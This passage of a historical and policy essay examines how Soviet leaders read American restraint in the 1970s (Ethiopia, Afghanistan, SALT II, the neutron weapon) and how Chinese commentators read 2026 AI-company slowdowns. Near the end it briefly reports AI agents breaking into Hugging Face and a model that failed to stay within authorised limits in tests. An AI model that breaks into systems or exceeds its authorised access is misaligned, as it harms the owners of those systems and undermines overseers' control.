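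Washington did warn Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, Carter wrote to Brezhnev on 21 December 1977 that he hoped they could keep African disputes from growing into larger conflicts, and in January he told Ponomarev that Moscow risked a confrontation. The airlift continued, and on 14 February 1978 Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, told Dobrynin that he wanted all foreign troops out of Ethiopia and Somalia promptly, and a firm commitment that the Ethiopians and Cubans would not cross into Somalia. The Cubans stayed in Ethiopia, but the advance stopped at the border in March, and Vance told Dobrynin that he was satisfied.

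Both hawks and doves can cite this outcome. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wanted to send a carrier task force to the region, but Vance and Harold Brown opposed him at a meeting on 22 February. A hawk would say that Moscow saw that no ships backed the American warnings and carried on. Soviet officials had some grounds for discounting the warnings. According to the Cuban ambassador in Ethiopia, Brzezinski's deputy visited and dropped his demand for the immediate removal of Soviet and Cuban advisers once Mengistu promised to stay neutral.

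A dove would answer that the invasion of Somalia, which Washington most wanted to prevent, did not happen, even without an American carrier there. But Moscow had reasons of its own to stop at the border. Invading Somalia would have lost it the African support that made the operation easy. It is therefore impossible to say how much the American warnings mattered.

The published Soviet records on Ethiopia are thinner than those on Afghanistan, and historians have no full record of a Politburo debate about the American response. Dobrynin later judged that intervening in Angola and on the Horn had been a serious mistake, because it convinced Americans that Moscow had begun a general offensive in Africa, which he said it had not. In *Confrontation Conciliation 1976–1991*, Brune and Burns quote him as saying that détente was "to a certain extent buried" in the rivalry over the Third World. If his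 colleagues misjudged the American reaction that badly, they probably had no careful estimate of American weakness either.

### Afghanistan, March and December 1979

A communist party seized power in Afghanistan in April 1978, but by March 1979 it was losing control. Part of the army in the western city of Herat joined an uprising, and President Nur Mohammad Taraki asked for Soviet troops. The Politburo discussed his request from 17 to 19 March, and transcripts of those discussions are available.

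The Politburo members began by insisting that they could not lose Afghanistan. They changed course on the second day, after Kosygin had spoken to Taraki by telephone and learned how little support his government had. Andropov said that they could keep it in power only "with the aid of our bayonets", and that this was unacceptable. Gromyko agreed, saying that the Soviet army would be fighting the Afghan people. He also warned that sending troops would sacrifice détente and SALT II, which he described as the highest political priority, that Brezhnev's meeting with Carter would not take place, and that China would gain. Brezhnev endorsed the decision not to send troops.

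Nobody in these discussions worried that American forces would fight for Afghanistan. If anything American deterred the Politburo, it was the prospect of losing a treaty it wanted and the summit to sign it. Gromyko's argument supports the goodwill reading only loosely, since it required him to believe that the United States would still deliver something valuable if Moscow behaved, not that Carter was benevolent. His argument might have failed without Andropov's point about bayonets.

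By December, much of what Gromyko had wanted to protect was lost or at risk. Carter and Brezhnev had signed SALT II in June, but by autumn the Senate looked unlikely to approve it. Washington had protested in September about a Soviet brigade in Cuba, and NATO was about to approve the deployment of new missiles in Western Europe.

A small calculation shows why this matters. The United States was not going to take Afghanistan back, so Moscow would keep its gain G and pay a price C if Washington retaliated, which it would do with probability p. The value of sending troops is then:

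G − p × C

With invented values of G = 2 and p = 0.9, G − pC is −1.6 if C is 4, as it might have been in March, and 1.1 if C has fallen to 1 by December. The result turns positive even though p, the Soviet estimate of American resolve, is equally high in both months.

Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, described the decision in roughly these terms before it happened. On 4 December he wrote that Moscow appeared to have concluded that the advantages of intervening outweighed "the inevitable price" in regional and American reactions. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he thought the confusion in Tehran and the prospect of American military action there had contributed. Iranian students had seized the American embassy a month before, and US warships were gathering in the region. To Moscow, it looked as if the United States might soon move closer to the Soviet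 border.

The Soviet leaders also feared losing Afghanistan to the Americans. Taraki's deputy, Hafizullah Amin, had overthrown him in September and had him killed in October. In a letter to Brezhnev in early December, Andropov reported signs that Amin might turn to the West, including secret contacts with an American agent. Historians know the letter from notes that Dobrynin supplied for a 1995 conference at Lysebu, Norway. General Aleksandr Lyakhovsky, who later wrote a history of the war, says that Andropov and Ustinov also warned Brezhnev that American missiles might one day be based in Afghanistan.

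Kornienko recalled that Gromyko opposed sending troops to Afghanistan until Taraki's murder, after which Gromyko stopped discussing the subject with him. The heads of the General Staff also objected, but Ustinov overruled them. On 12 December, the day NATO approved its missiles, the Politburo agreed to the operation. The record is a single handwritten page that refers to Afghanistan as "A" and gives no reasons. *Détente's Decline and Soviet Overreach, 1973–1979* recounts that in the last week of the month, Soviet columns crossed the Amu Darya river and commandos stormed the palace and killed Amin. When Dobrynin raised his worries, Brezhnev assured him that the operation would be over in three or four weeks.

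That answer was complacent about the Afghans, but nobody in the surviving record of the December decision argues that the American retreats in Vietnam and Angola, or the cancellation of the B-1 bomber, had made the invasion safe.

### What Hopf found in Soviet statements

The three cases do not show whether American retreats changed how Soviet leaders saw the United States in general. American governments had often fought in minor countries more to show Moscow that they would fight elsewhere than for the sake of those countries, on the theory that backing down in one place would weaken American credibility everywhere. In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Hopf asked whether Moscow had drawn the lessons this policy assumed.

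He collected several hundred public statements by Politburo members and by academic specialists and journalists who wrote on foreign affairs. For each event, he recorded what these officials and commentators concluded about American resolve in the "periphery", meaning places where the United States had little at stake, and whether they thought it affected American resolve in strategic areas such as Western Europe and Japan. He also recorded what they said about American allies and the prospects for further revolutions nearby.

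Hopf divided his cases into Soviet gains and Soviet losses. The gains were Vietnam; Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan, taken together; and the revolutions in Iran and Nicaragua. The losses were the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, the Middle East between 1967 and 1980, and the 1966 coup in Ghana that removed a leader friendly to Moscow.

Hopf found hardly any sign that Soviet leaders concluded from their gains that the United States would be less likely to defend Europe, or that its frightened allies would start to drift away. They should have drawn both conclusions if credibility were indivisible. Vietnam made Soviet speakers more hopeful about liberation movements, and some said so loudly. But they still described the United States as committed to Europe and Japan, because they saw no reason why giving up a place of little value would lead it to give up one of great value. They expected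 it to keep resisting even in the Third World, and after Angola and Ethiopia they wrote more about new American preparations to intervene.

Soviet leaders often believed the opposite of what American policy-makers feared about U.S. allies. The Americans assumed that confronting Moscow in distant places would reassure the Europeans, while Brezhnev thought it alarmed and annoyed them.

Hopf calls Vietnam a crucial case, meaning one where every condition favors the theory being tested. The United States had fought there for years, losing many lives and spending heavily, and its presidents had said repeatedly that its credibility was at stake. Its defeat was complete and televised. The Soviet observers were Marxists whose doctrine already held that capitalism was in decline. If that defeat did not persuade them that American promises were worthless elsewhere, a Senate vote about Angola was unlikely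 to. In his chapter titles, Hopf writes that the theory does not pass this test and that it fails "another easy test" in Iran and Nicaragua.

In Hopf's account, deterrence worked better in the Middle East. Soviet leaders took the loss of Egypt seriously, though they lost it mostly to American diplomacy and aid. They learned less from Grenada, where the Americans used force. Hopf's revised theory therefore keeps deterrence but relies less on fighting small wars to sustain it.

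### Three replies to Hopf

The Soviet press offers some evidence of what Soviet leaders thought, although leaders do not publish their calculations. Brezhnev could have told the Politburo that the Americans were finished and told *Pravda* that they remained dangerous, because he wanted arms control and did not want to provoke a backlash. But *The Soviet Press on Soviet Foreign Policy*, whose subtitle calls it "a usually reliable source", points out that governments have an interest in letting rivals know what matters to them. Soviet speakers also had strong reasons to exaggerate American decline for audiences at home and in the Third World, so their caution about American resolve in Europe carries some weight. The private record of August 1975 is consistent with that caution, since Brezhnev refused Castro partly out of worry about Washington. The archives may still change this picture for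 Ethiopia.

A second reply comes from memoirs and interviews. Westad quotes a former senior Soviet official who remembered feeling in the mid-1970s that "the world was turning in our direction", and other veterans have said much the same. These recollections should be taken seriously, but they are compatible with everything Hopf found. A Soviet official could feel that Africa was turning socialist and still be quite sure that the Americans would fight for West Germany.

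The best reply to Hopf grants his findings but argues that they do not matter much. To intervene in Angola, Moscow needed only a reasonable expectation that the Americans would not send troops there that year, not a general theory of American weakness, and after Vietnam it had that expectation. Hopf studied the lessons leaders drew after events, not the odds they estimated beforehand. His evidence counts heavily against the fear that retreat in Africa would invite an attack in Europe, but much less against the narrower worry that retreat in one part of Africa would invite a move in another.

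Ethiopia fits that narrow version of the weakness reading best. Soviet leaders had just succeeded in Angola, continued the airlift despite repeated warnings, and stopped where it suited them. Even there, Washington's lack of interest in defending an aggressor explains as much as any loss of nerve. The refusals of August 1975 and March 1979 are closest to the goodwill reading, because both times Moscow held back to protect its relations with the Americans. The decision of December 1979 fits the irrelevance reading, because Soviet leaders acted out of fear for a neighbouring regime and American restraint played no part in the argument. The Angolan decision, if Moscow took it in October 1975 as Westad says, fits none of the readings neatly, because Moscow acted in the belief that Washington was pushing forward.

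Karen Brutents, who helped to run Soviet policy towards Africa and Asia from the International Department, later argued that Angola led to Ethiopia, and Ethiopia to Afghanistan, because the first success gave Moscow an inflated idea of its ability to control left-wing movements abroad. Westad thinks this is a good point but wants more documents before generalising from it. If Brutents was right, the American withdrawal from Angola helped to bring about the later Soviet interventions by giving Moscow an easy victory.

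## What the Politburo made of Carter's concessions and pressure

Hopf worked from Soviet leaders' public statements. For the Carter years, historians also have a few records of what those leaders said to each other, to American visitors and to an ally. Most are excerpts, and the leaders never discuss American restraint as a general question in them. But they discuss why Carter behaved as he did and react to two of his offers of restraint.

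### The deep cuts of March 1977

Carter's correspondence with Brezhnev was already going badly when Carter made his first offer. On 4 March 1977, Carter complained that Brezhnev's last letter had not recognised his "good intentions" (Dobrynin, 1977, *Record of the Conversation with Z. Brzezinski*). Brezhnev replied on 15 March that his tone was businesslike and respectful (Dobrynin, 1977). He added that he could not react differently to questions that went beyond relations between states, evidently meaning human rights.

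The offer concerned SALT II. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev had agreed that the next treaty should allow each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including 1,320 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. The negotiators then could not agree on American cruise missiles or the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that the Americans thought could reach the United States. Vance took two proposals to Moscow at the end of March. One was to sign the Vladivostok terms and leave both disputes for later. The other, which he preferred, went much further. The table compares its terms with what each side had or was building.

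| Item | Proposed limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 1,800–2,000 | Had about 2,150 | Had about 2,550 |
| Launchers for missiles with multiple warheads | 1,100–1,200 | Had 1,046 in 1979 | Had 752 in 1979 |
| ICBMs with multiple warheads | 550 | Had 550 | Had 608 in 1979, with more to come |
| Large modern ICBMs | 150 | Had none | Planned about 300 SS-18s |
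| New or improved ICBMs | None | Would stop the MX and improvements to Minuteman | Would stop improvements to the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 |
| Cruise missiles | Range of up to 2,500 km | Would keep most of its programme | Was well behind |

The terms come from the text Vance handed to Gromyko on 28 March, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977). The Soviet total in the first row is an estimate. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that Moscow would have to remove about 300 systems to meet a later ceiling of 2,250.

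The equal limits would have required larger cuts from the Soviet Union. To get down to 2,000 launchers and bombers, the United States would have removed about 150 and the Soviet Union about 550. The limit of 550 ICBMs with multiple warheads equaled the number of Minuteman IIIs already in American silos. For the Soviet Union, it would have meant halving the planned SS-18 force and cutting short the other two missile programs. Even if each of the 150 SS-18s carried ten warheads and the other 400 missiles were SS-19s with six, the total would have been 3,900. Soviet planners were aiming for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads, and a few hundred single-warhead missiles would not have made up the difference. Moscow would also have had to abandon the improved versions of all three missiles, which it had begun developing the year before.

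Vance had previewed the plan for Dobrynin a week earlier, including most of the numbers. Dobrynin (1977) reports in *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* that he told Vance the Americans were obviously seeking a "one-sided advantage" and asked what the Soviet Union would get in return. Vance's main answer was that the United States would agree not to build the MX, a large and accurate mobile missile. He admitted that the overall reduction would hit the Soviet side harder, but argued that the limit on multiple warheads would hit the American side harder. That was true only of future weapons such as Trident, since the United States had fewer multiple-warhead launchers than even the lower figure allowed.

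Soviet generals, who feared accurate American warheads, had some reason to like the offer, because it would have stopped the MX and frozen the Minuteman III as it was. But Moscow would immediately have had to give up missiles it already had or was about to deploy, in exchange for protection against a missile that did not exist yet. It would also have had to trust the Americans to keep the bargain for years, which Gromyko told Vance he found difficult. Carter was reopening terms Ford had agreed to, and Gromyko asked whether the next American government would throw this agreement "into the bin" just as easily.

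Gromyko also thought the Soviet Union had already given something up for a treaty. In July 1975 it had agreed to count every missile of a type tested even once with multiple warheads as a multiple-warhead missile, whether or not it carried them. Kissinger had called this a major concession, but Gromyko said he had seen no sign that Washington valued it. He had made the concession conditional on a settlement over cruise missiles, and Vance's plan left most of those missiles unrestricted. In exchange, the Americans would stop counting the Backfire as a strategic weapon, provided Moscow did not deploy it as one. Gromyko said this amounted to giving the Soviet Union "what already belongs to us".

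A negotiator may exaggerate his indignation to get better terms, so Gromyko's speech to Vance is imperfect evidence of what he believed. Dobrynin's reaction is slightly better evidence, because he called the plan one-sided before Moscow had seen it. Both men also had good grounds for the complaint, given the plan's numbers. This offer fits the self-serving reading better than any other American offer of the decade, although Carter probably did want fewer weapons on both sides.

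NZPA-Reuter's *Quiet start to new arms-cuts talks* reported that the Soviet leadership rejected both American proposals. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, Vance and Gromyko broke the deadlock in May by agreeing on a framework in Geneva. The treaty that followed was far more modest than the March plan, and a Soviet official could have concluded that refusal worked. Brezhnev seems to have remembered mainly the American reversal on Vladivostok. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* notes that he had staked his prestige on Vladivostok, and at Vienna in June 1979 he asked Carter what would happen to SALT if one side started revising its decisions or acting as if they did not exist. The National Security Archive takes this as an obvious reference to March 1977.

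### The Politburo on 27 April 1978

Vance returned to Moscow in April 1978, two weeks after Carter had deferred the neutron weapon. On 27 April Brezhnev told the Politburo about his conversation with Vance. The working transcript, *CPSU CC Politburo Transcript, 27 April 1978* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1978), lists his five aims. He wanted Vance to confirm the Soviet understanding of the arms talks, and he wanted to complain that Carter kept swinging between promises of better relations and calls for more weapons. He also meant to repeat the Soviet position on a summit, give advance notice of the Soviet response on the neutron weapon, and rebuff any complaint about Soviet and Cuban conduct in Africa.

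Brezhnev was particularly pleased with how the last of these had gone. He said the rebuff was so strong that Vance "was not glad that he had raised that issue" and had to defend himself. This was six weeks after the Ethiopian advance had stopped at the Somali border. Brezhnev did not tell his colleagues what the United States might do if Soviet intervention continued, and none of them asked.

The discussion that followed was almost entirely praise for Brezhnev. Suslov said he had done very well, Kosygin thought Vance would have to reflect on many issues, and Ustinov approved of what Brezhnev had said about strategic weapons. Brezhnev had called the tone of the talk correct and friendly, but the others, who had read the transcript, admired it for being sharp and aggressive. They seem to have thought toughness was the right thing to compliment.

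The only remark about American motives came from Suslov, who said Carter had "a great desire to meet with Leonid Il'ich". Suslov may only have been flattering Brezhnev, who had just said that Carter kept hinting at a meeting. But leaders who believe the other side wants a summit more than they do have a reason to wait for better terms.

### The neutron weapon

In the transcript, Brezhnev calls the coming Soviet measures "steps in response to Carter's decision" to defer the neutron weapon. He evidently thought the deferral called for an answer, but he did not praise Carter for it or warn that it was a trick. He also did not claim it as a victory for the Soviet propaganda campaign against the weapon, although the campaign had run in Western Europe for months and the colleagues he was addressing would have enjoyed the credit.

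Brezhnev's answer conceded little. In a speech to the Communist youth league on 25 April, he promised that the Soviet Union would not produce a neutron bomb if the United States did not. Chernyaev, who had followed the drafting from the International Department, thought little of the promise. *The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev, 1978* records, in the entry for 29 April, Carter's retort that the Soviet Union had no need of a weapon designed to stop massed tanks, since it was the side with the tanks. "So we only exposed ourselves," Chernyaev wrote.

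An earlier draft of the speech had gone much further. According to Chernyaev, it announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw army units and 1,000 tanks from Czechoslovakia and East Germany. He had heard that Gromyko and Suslov blocked this, while Ustinov, the defence minister, was apparently in favour. He does not say that anyone drafted the withdrawal as a reply to Carter. It would still have been a good one, because Carter had tied his final decision to Soviet restraint and the weapon's purpose was to stop those tanks. The Politburo therefore had a draft on the table that would have matched American restraint with Soviet restraint, and it cut the part that mattered. (Brezhnev did announce the withdrawal of 1,000 tanks from East Germany in October 1979, when NATO was about to approve its new missiles.)

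The same diary entry raises doubts about how much Brezhnev had to do with this. Chernyaev believed the Politburo had approved a substitute text in Brezhnev's presence, and that Brezhnev had not realised it differed from the one sent out in his name. In May Chernyaev went with him to West Germany, where Brezhnev read a group of German communists a note written for his meeting with Willy Brandt, the former chancellor.

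In a speech to the Politburo on June 8, Brezhnev did not mention the deferral. He mentioned neutron arms only once, as one of the weapons that NATO representatives were agitating for. Carter had ordered work on the missile warhead and artillery weapon to continue, so the Soviet leaders had some reason to treat the matter as open. On this evidence, they saw the deferral as a tactical move that needed a public reply, and it did not improve their opinion of Carter.

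### Brezhnev's speech of 8 June 1978

In *Speech by L.I. Brezhnev to CPSU CC Politburo*, Brezhnev (1978) spoke mainly about why relations with the United States had deteriorated. He put most of the blame on the "growing aggression" of Carter's foreign policy and named Brzezinski as the worst of the president's advisers. He said that Carter, besides giving way to anti-Soviet pressure, meant to run for re-election on a return to the Cold War. He also accused the United States of deliberately slowing the arms talks, planning new weapons decades ahead, drawing close to China and bringing a new colonialism to Africa.

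He did not mention the B-1 or any other weapon that the United States had given up, though he had room in the speech to dismiss such acts as tricks or attribute them to weakness.

Brezhnev told the Politburo that "passivity here is inadmissible," but he proposed only three documents. The newspapers would carry an unsigned article on Carter's policy, ending with a calm reaffirmation of détente. The Warsaw Pact would issue a statement on NATO, in milder language so that the Romanians would sign it. The Soviet government would publish a declaration on Africa, apparently the June statement that promised "all conceivable support" to liberation movements. American critics quoted that promise as proof of Soviet confidence, although the leaders who ordered the declaration were talking about an American offensive.

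The National Security Archive describes Brezhnev as "primed by Gromyko" for this session, but Chernyaev's entry of 11 June suggests otherwise. He wrote that Gromyko and his ministry did not think anything special was going on. Ponomarev, Chernyaev's chief, was the one who reached Brezhnev, "alarmed" him and supplied material for the speech, which Chernyaev helped to edit. Ponomarev came back from the session delighted that Gromyko's calm had been shaken. Chernyaev was not in the room and disliked both men's methods, so he may have overrated his department's part. But his account explains why the remedies in the speech were all declarations, which were what his department produced.

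If he was right, the Soviet leaders disagreed about Carter even in the week they spoke most harshly about him. The foreign minister thought the trouble was ordinary, while a party secretary who favored propaganda thought it was dangerous. Brezhnev read out the secretary's view, and the others approved it.

### The "decisive rebuff"

Seven weeks later, on 25 July 1978, Brezhnev talked with Honecker, the East German leader, in the Crimea. According to the East German record, *Meeting of East German leader Erich Honecker and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev* (1978, Wilson Center Digital Archive), Brezhnev said that Carter had "moderated his tone after the decisive rebuff we gave him". He did not specify the rebuff, but he probably meant the June statements. His remark is direct evidence that he credited a softer American line to Soviet pressure, as the doctrine of the correlation of forces would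 have led him to do.

Chernyaev had noticed the softening a month earlier and explained it differently. On 25 June, after *Pravda* had printed the article on Carter's policy, he wrote that the noise now came from the Soviet side, because Carter and Vance had begun a "rollback", apparently meaning a retreat. He called the American attack an "internal" affair. He thought Carter had been speaking to voters and Congress, and that the Soviet statements had done little to change his tone.

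The KGB also gave Brezhnev reason to believe that firmness worked. On 29 March 1977, while Vance was in Moscow, its *US concern about Shcharansky* (1977) described to the Central Committee how American diplomats and foreign correspondents had reacted to the campaign against dissidents. The KGB reported that they thought the campaign showed Moscow was firmly resolved not to allow interference in its affairs, and that they saw the arrest of Anatoly Shcharansky, an activist for Jewish emigration, as its high point. The KGB had made the arrest, so it was reporting on the success of its own work.

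Shcharansky went on trial in July 1978, and Brezhnev told Honecker that the protests in the West had been an attempt to test Soviet strength. He thought the outcome should teach the organisers a lesson "once and for all". Chernyaev saw the damage the trials were doing. On 14 July he wrote in his diary that the whole West was going crazy over them, "from Carter to the French communists", who had joined a street demonstration against Moscow for the first time. By the end of August he had concluded, though only in his diary, that Westerners were hostile because the Soviet Union kept "sticking our nose everywhere", and that the best thing it could do for peace was to turn inward. He thought the atmosphere would then change radically in five to ten years. Few people in Moscow came closer to saying that Soviet restraint might produce American goodwill.

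Brezhnev's remark to Honecker is limited evidence that he saw American weakness. He credited Soviet pressure with changing Carter's tone, but in the same sentence denied that anything important had changed. He said the Americans were still stepping up the arms race, delaying the talks and campaigning on human rights. He was also reassuring an ally who depended on Soviet firmness. Nor did he describe the United States as a rival in decline. He said he could not cut military spending because NATO, and especially the United States, was building up its forces, and he admitted that modern weapons were a heavy burden on the Soviet economy.

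Brezhnev also complained that the Americans had refused a Soviet offer for both sides to renounce new ICBMs for the whole term of the treaty. The Soviets had themselves refused an American proposal to ban new ICBMs in March 1977. By the summer of 1978 the improved Soviet missiles were a year from service, while the MX was still in development, so a ban limited to new types would have constrained the Americans more than before. Each government could see that the other's proposal favored the side making it.

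### Hard bargaining in the autumn

Carter made another concession that autumn, on cruise missiles. In his memoirs, quoted in the State Department's *July–December 1978*, Vance recalled going to Moscow in late October and telling Gromyko that the Soviets had missed a chance to conclude the treaty. He wrote that they did not seem to understand that Carter had made a serious attempt at an agreement and had gone as far as he could on a politically difficult issue.

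Chernyaev's diary gives some idea of why Moscow did not respond. On 13 November Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, briefed a group that was about to receive American senators. He said the two sides were bargaining hard over whether a bomber could carry 25 or 30 missiles and whether to encode data from missile tests. Arbatov of the USA Institute came to Chernyaev's office afterwards, furious. He said the country needed money for reform, at least as much as SALT II would cost, and the negotiators were posturing over missiles "as if otherwise the U.S. would go to war against us tomorrow".

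Arbatov suspected that Gromyko was holding out because a treaty would require Brezhnev to travel to the United States, and Brezhnev's colleagues did not want to put him on show in his condition. Arbatov admitted that this was only a gut feeling. At the time, Brezhnev was refusing to meet the senators, though he made time for Mengistu, the Ethiopian ruler. He received the senators a few days later, after his aide Aleksandrov talked him into it. If Arbatov was even partly right, an American concession could fail in Moscow for reasons that had nothing to do with weapons and that no American could have guessed.

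### Worry about Soviet power in 1980

In a 1999 article that Trachtenberg quotes, the historian Mark Kramer reported that the Politburo transcripts from 1980 were "full of apprehensive comments about the Soviet Union's relative power". Kramer was arguing with Wohlforth, who thought that Soviet leaders only began to agonise over their country's relative decline in the early 1980s and that this worry led to Gorbachev's reforms. Kramer replied that Soviet leaders were already worried under Brezhnev but had not reformed, and that ideology must therefore have mattered more than Wohlforth allowed.

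Kramer finds that Soviet leaders were privately anxious in 1980 about how they compared with the United States, even though they had watched it leave Vietnam, lose in Angola and go without a serious increase in its defence budget for most of a decade. This counts against the view that they had come to see it as a spent power. But 1980 was an unusual year. Carter had answered the invasion of Afghanistan with sanctions and a larger defence budget, and strikes broke out in Poland that summer. In October the Politburo considered a memorandum, listed by the National Security Archive, that warned Soviet ambassadors about American military cooperation with China. Soviet leaders could still have been confident in 1976, before these events.

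Some of the anxiety predated the invasion of Afghanistan. In July 1978, Brezhnev complained to Honecker about the burden of weapons and about Washington's "Chinese card." Trachtenberg argues that Soviet leaders had known about their country's economic problems since the late 1960s. If so, the leaders who sent arms to Angola already had doubts about Soviet strength, though they could still have expected little American resistance in Africa.

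The doubts affected Soviet policy in Poland, where Moscow had far more at stake than in Angola. On 10 December 1981, Andropov told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would not send troops even if Poland fell "under the control of Solidarity", the independent trade union. Trachtenberg notes that none of Andropov's colleagues objected. One reason Andropov gave was that the West would impose burdensome economic and political sanctions, and that Soviet leaders had to put their own country first.

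## How Beijing has read American restraint on AI

American restraint on AI in 2026 came almost entirely from companies, whereas in the 1970s presidents and Congress had made the decisions to hold back. The US government refused to slow AI development and tightened its controls on chips for China. Chinese commentators therefore had several American positions to interpret. They paid most attention to an essay that called for both a slower pace and tighter controls on China.

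### What the Americans held back

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Afterwards the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By early December, however, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence.

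Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a stronger claim to have chosen its restraint freely. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to improve its alignment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to making them safer.

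Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between 12 and 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead. But Anthropic was mostly risking its position against other American companies. As long as one of them kept training at full speed, the United States lost little or none of its lead over China.

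Outsiders also cannot check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the Tech Trenches blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. The company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, and the blogger accepts that it probably did postpone something, since a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, although a change in stock indexes was forcing some funds to buy them anyway. The post also notes an earlier and longer case of restraint, when Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result.

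On 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research group GovAI, quotes him as writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led "authoritarian regimes", chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted to keep that lead "as large as possible". To protect it, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

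The government declined to slow AI development, leaving that to the companies. The day after the essay appeared, President Donald Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the AI companies "can slow down anytime they want to", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which was close to one of the measures against China that Amodei had requested.

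### Who answered, and with what authority

No records of the Chinese leadership's internal deliberations on any of this are available, only public statements. Historians of the Soviet Union can compare some Politburo transcripts with what *Pravda* printed. Many of the fullest Chinese statements appeared in English-language newspapers, whose editors write partly for foreigners. The table sorts the main responses by the reading each most resembles.

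| Speaker and date (2026) | Standing | Response | Nearest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun, 14 September | Foreign Ministry spokesman | Fearmongering and confrontation disrupt AI governance | None clearly |
| Commerce Ministry, by 14 September | Government ministry | The essay shows an American pursuit of technological hegemony | Self-serving |
| China Daily, 14 September | State-owned newspaper | The executives are working together to preserve American dominance | Self-serving |
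| Xin Qiang, 14 September | American studies scholar, Fudan University | Fear of China is pushing safety aside in Washington | Irrelevance: he sees little restraint |
| Ma Jihua, 16 September | Telecoms commentator | No company will really slow down | Self-serving, with disbelief |
| Li Yong, 16 September | Researcher at a trade association | The companies need an excuse because their spending has not won them a decisive lead | Self-serving, with some weakness |
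| Gao Wen, 2 December | Adviser to the state on AI | Development comes first | Irrelevance |
| Gong Ke, 2 December | Head of an AI strategy institute | People with vested interests should not set the pace | Self-serving, but commercially |

The most authoritative response, from Guo, was also the vaguest. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. He was complaining about how the Americans talked, and did not say that they were lying about the risks or had no intention of slowing down. Some later accounts made his statement harsher. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ministry called the proposals fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy, but the charge about supremacy came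 from China Daily.

The Commerce Ministry went further and called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan, who cites the party newspaper Global Times. Stan objects that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. The objection is fair, since the White House had just rejected the slowdown. But the ministry deals with export controls, and Amodei was asking Washington to do more of what it already did on those. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen whom Stan also quotes, argued that the difference between company and state can be ignored because an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once Americans say that AI will decide national security.

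China Daily's editorial most plainly expresses the view that American restraint is self-serving. It argued that the United States had failed to stop Chinese companies by restricting chips and was now turning to software restrictions. It called the support from Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" and said the coordination they proposed resembled "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

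In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Global Times quoted experts who mostly agreed. Ma Jihua said the American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for not yet having turned investors' money into an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, from a research academy under the Commerce Ministry, blamed an American habit of assuming that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

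The main claim of Qi's article is that the executives who wanted to slow down and the politicians who refused a moratorium shared one purpose, containing China. Its weakness is that if slowing down and refusing to slow down are both containment, no American decision about the pace of AI could count against it. A Chinese leader who accepted it would learn nothing about American intentions from a pause of any length.

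Global Times grouped Xin Qiang with the other critics, but he was complaining that the United States had shown too little restraint. In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, he said Americans feared that China would catch up if they slowed down or regulated more tightly, and that this fear was pushing safety and long-term risks aside. He also warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages, so he shared some of the others' suspicion, but a real American slowdown would have answered much of his complaint.

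### Why the self-serving reading came easily

Chinese critics did not need a theory of imperialism to find self-interest in Amodei's essay, because he had written it into the terms. Suppose the American lead over China is L months, and American companies give up s months by slowing down. His limit was:

s ≤ L

The remaining lead, L − s, can fall to zero but no lower. Chip controls increase L. If the lead were nine months, the companies could give up at most nine. If tighter controls stretched it to fifteen, they could give up fifteen, and the extra six months of American caution would come from slowing China's progress. As long as the companies respected this limit, an American pause could never cause China to overtake the United States.

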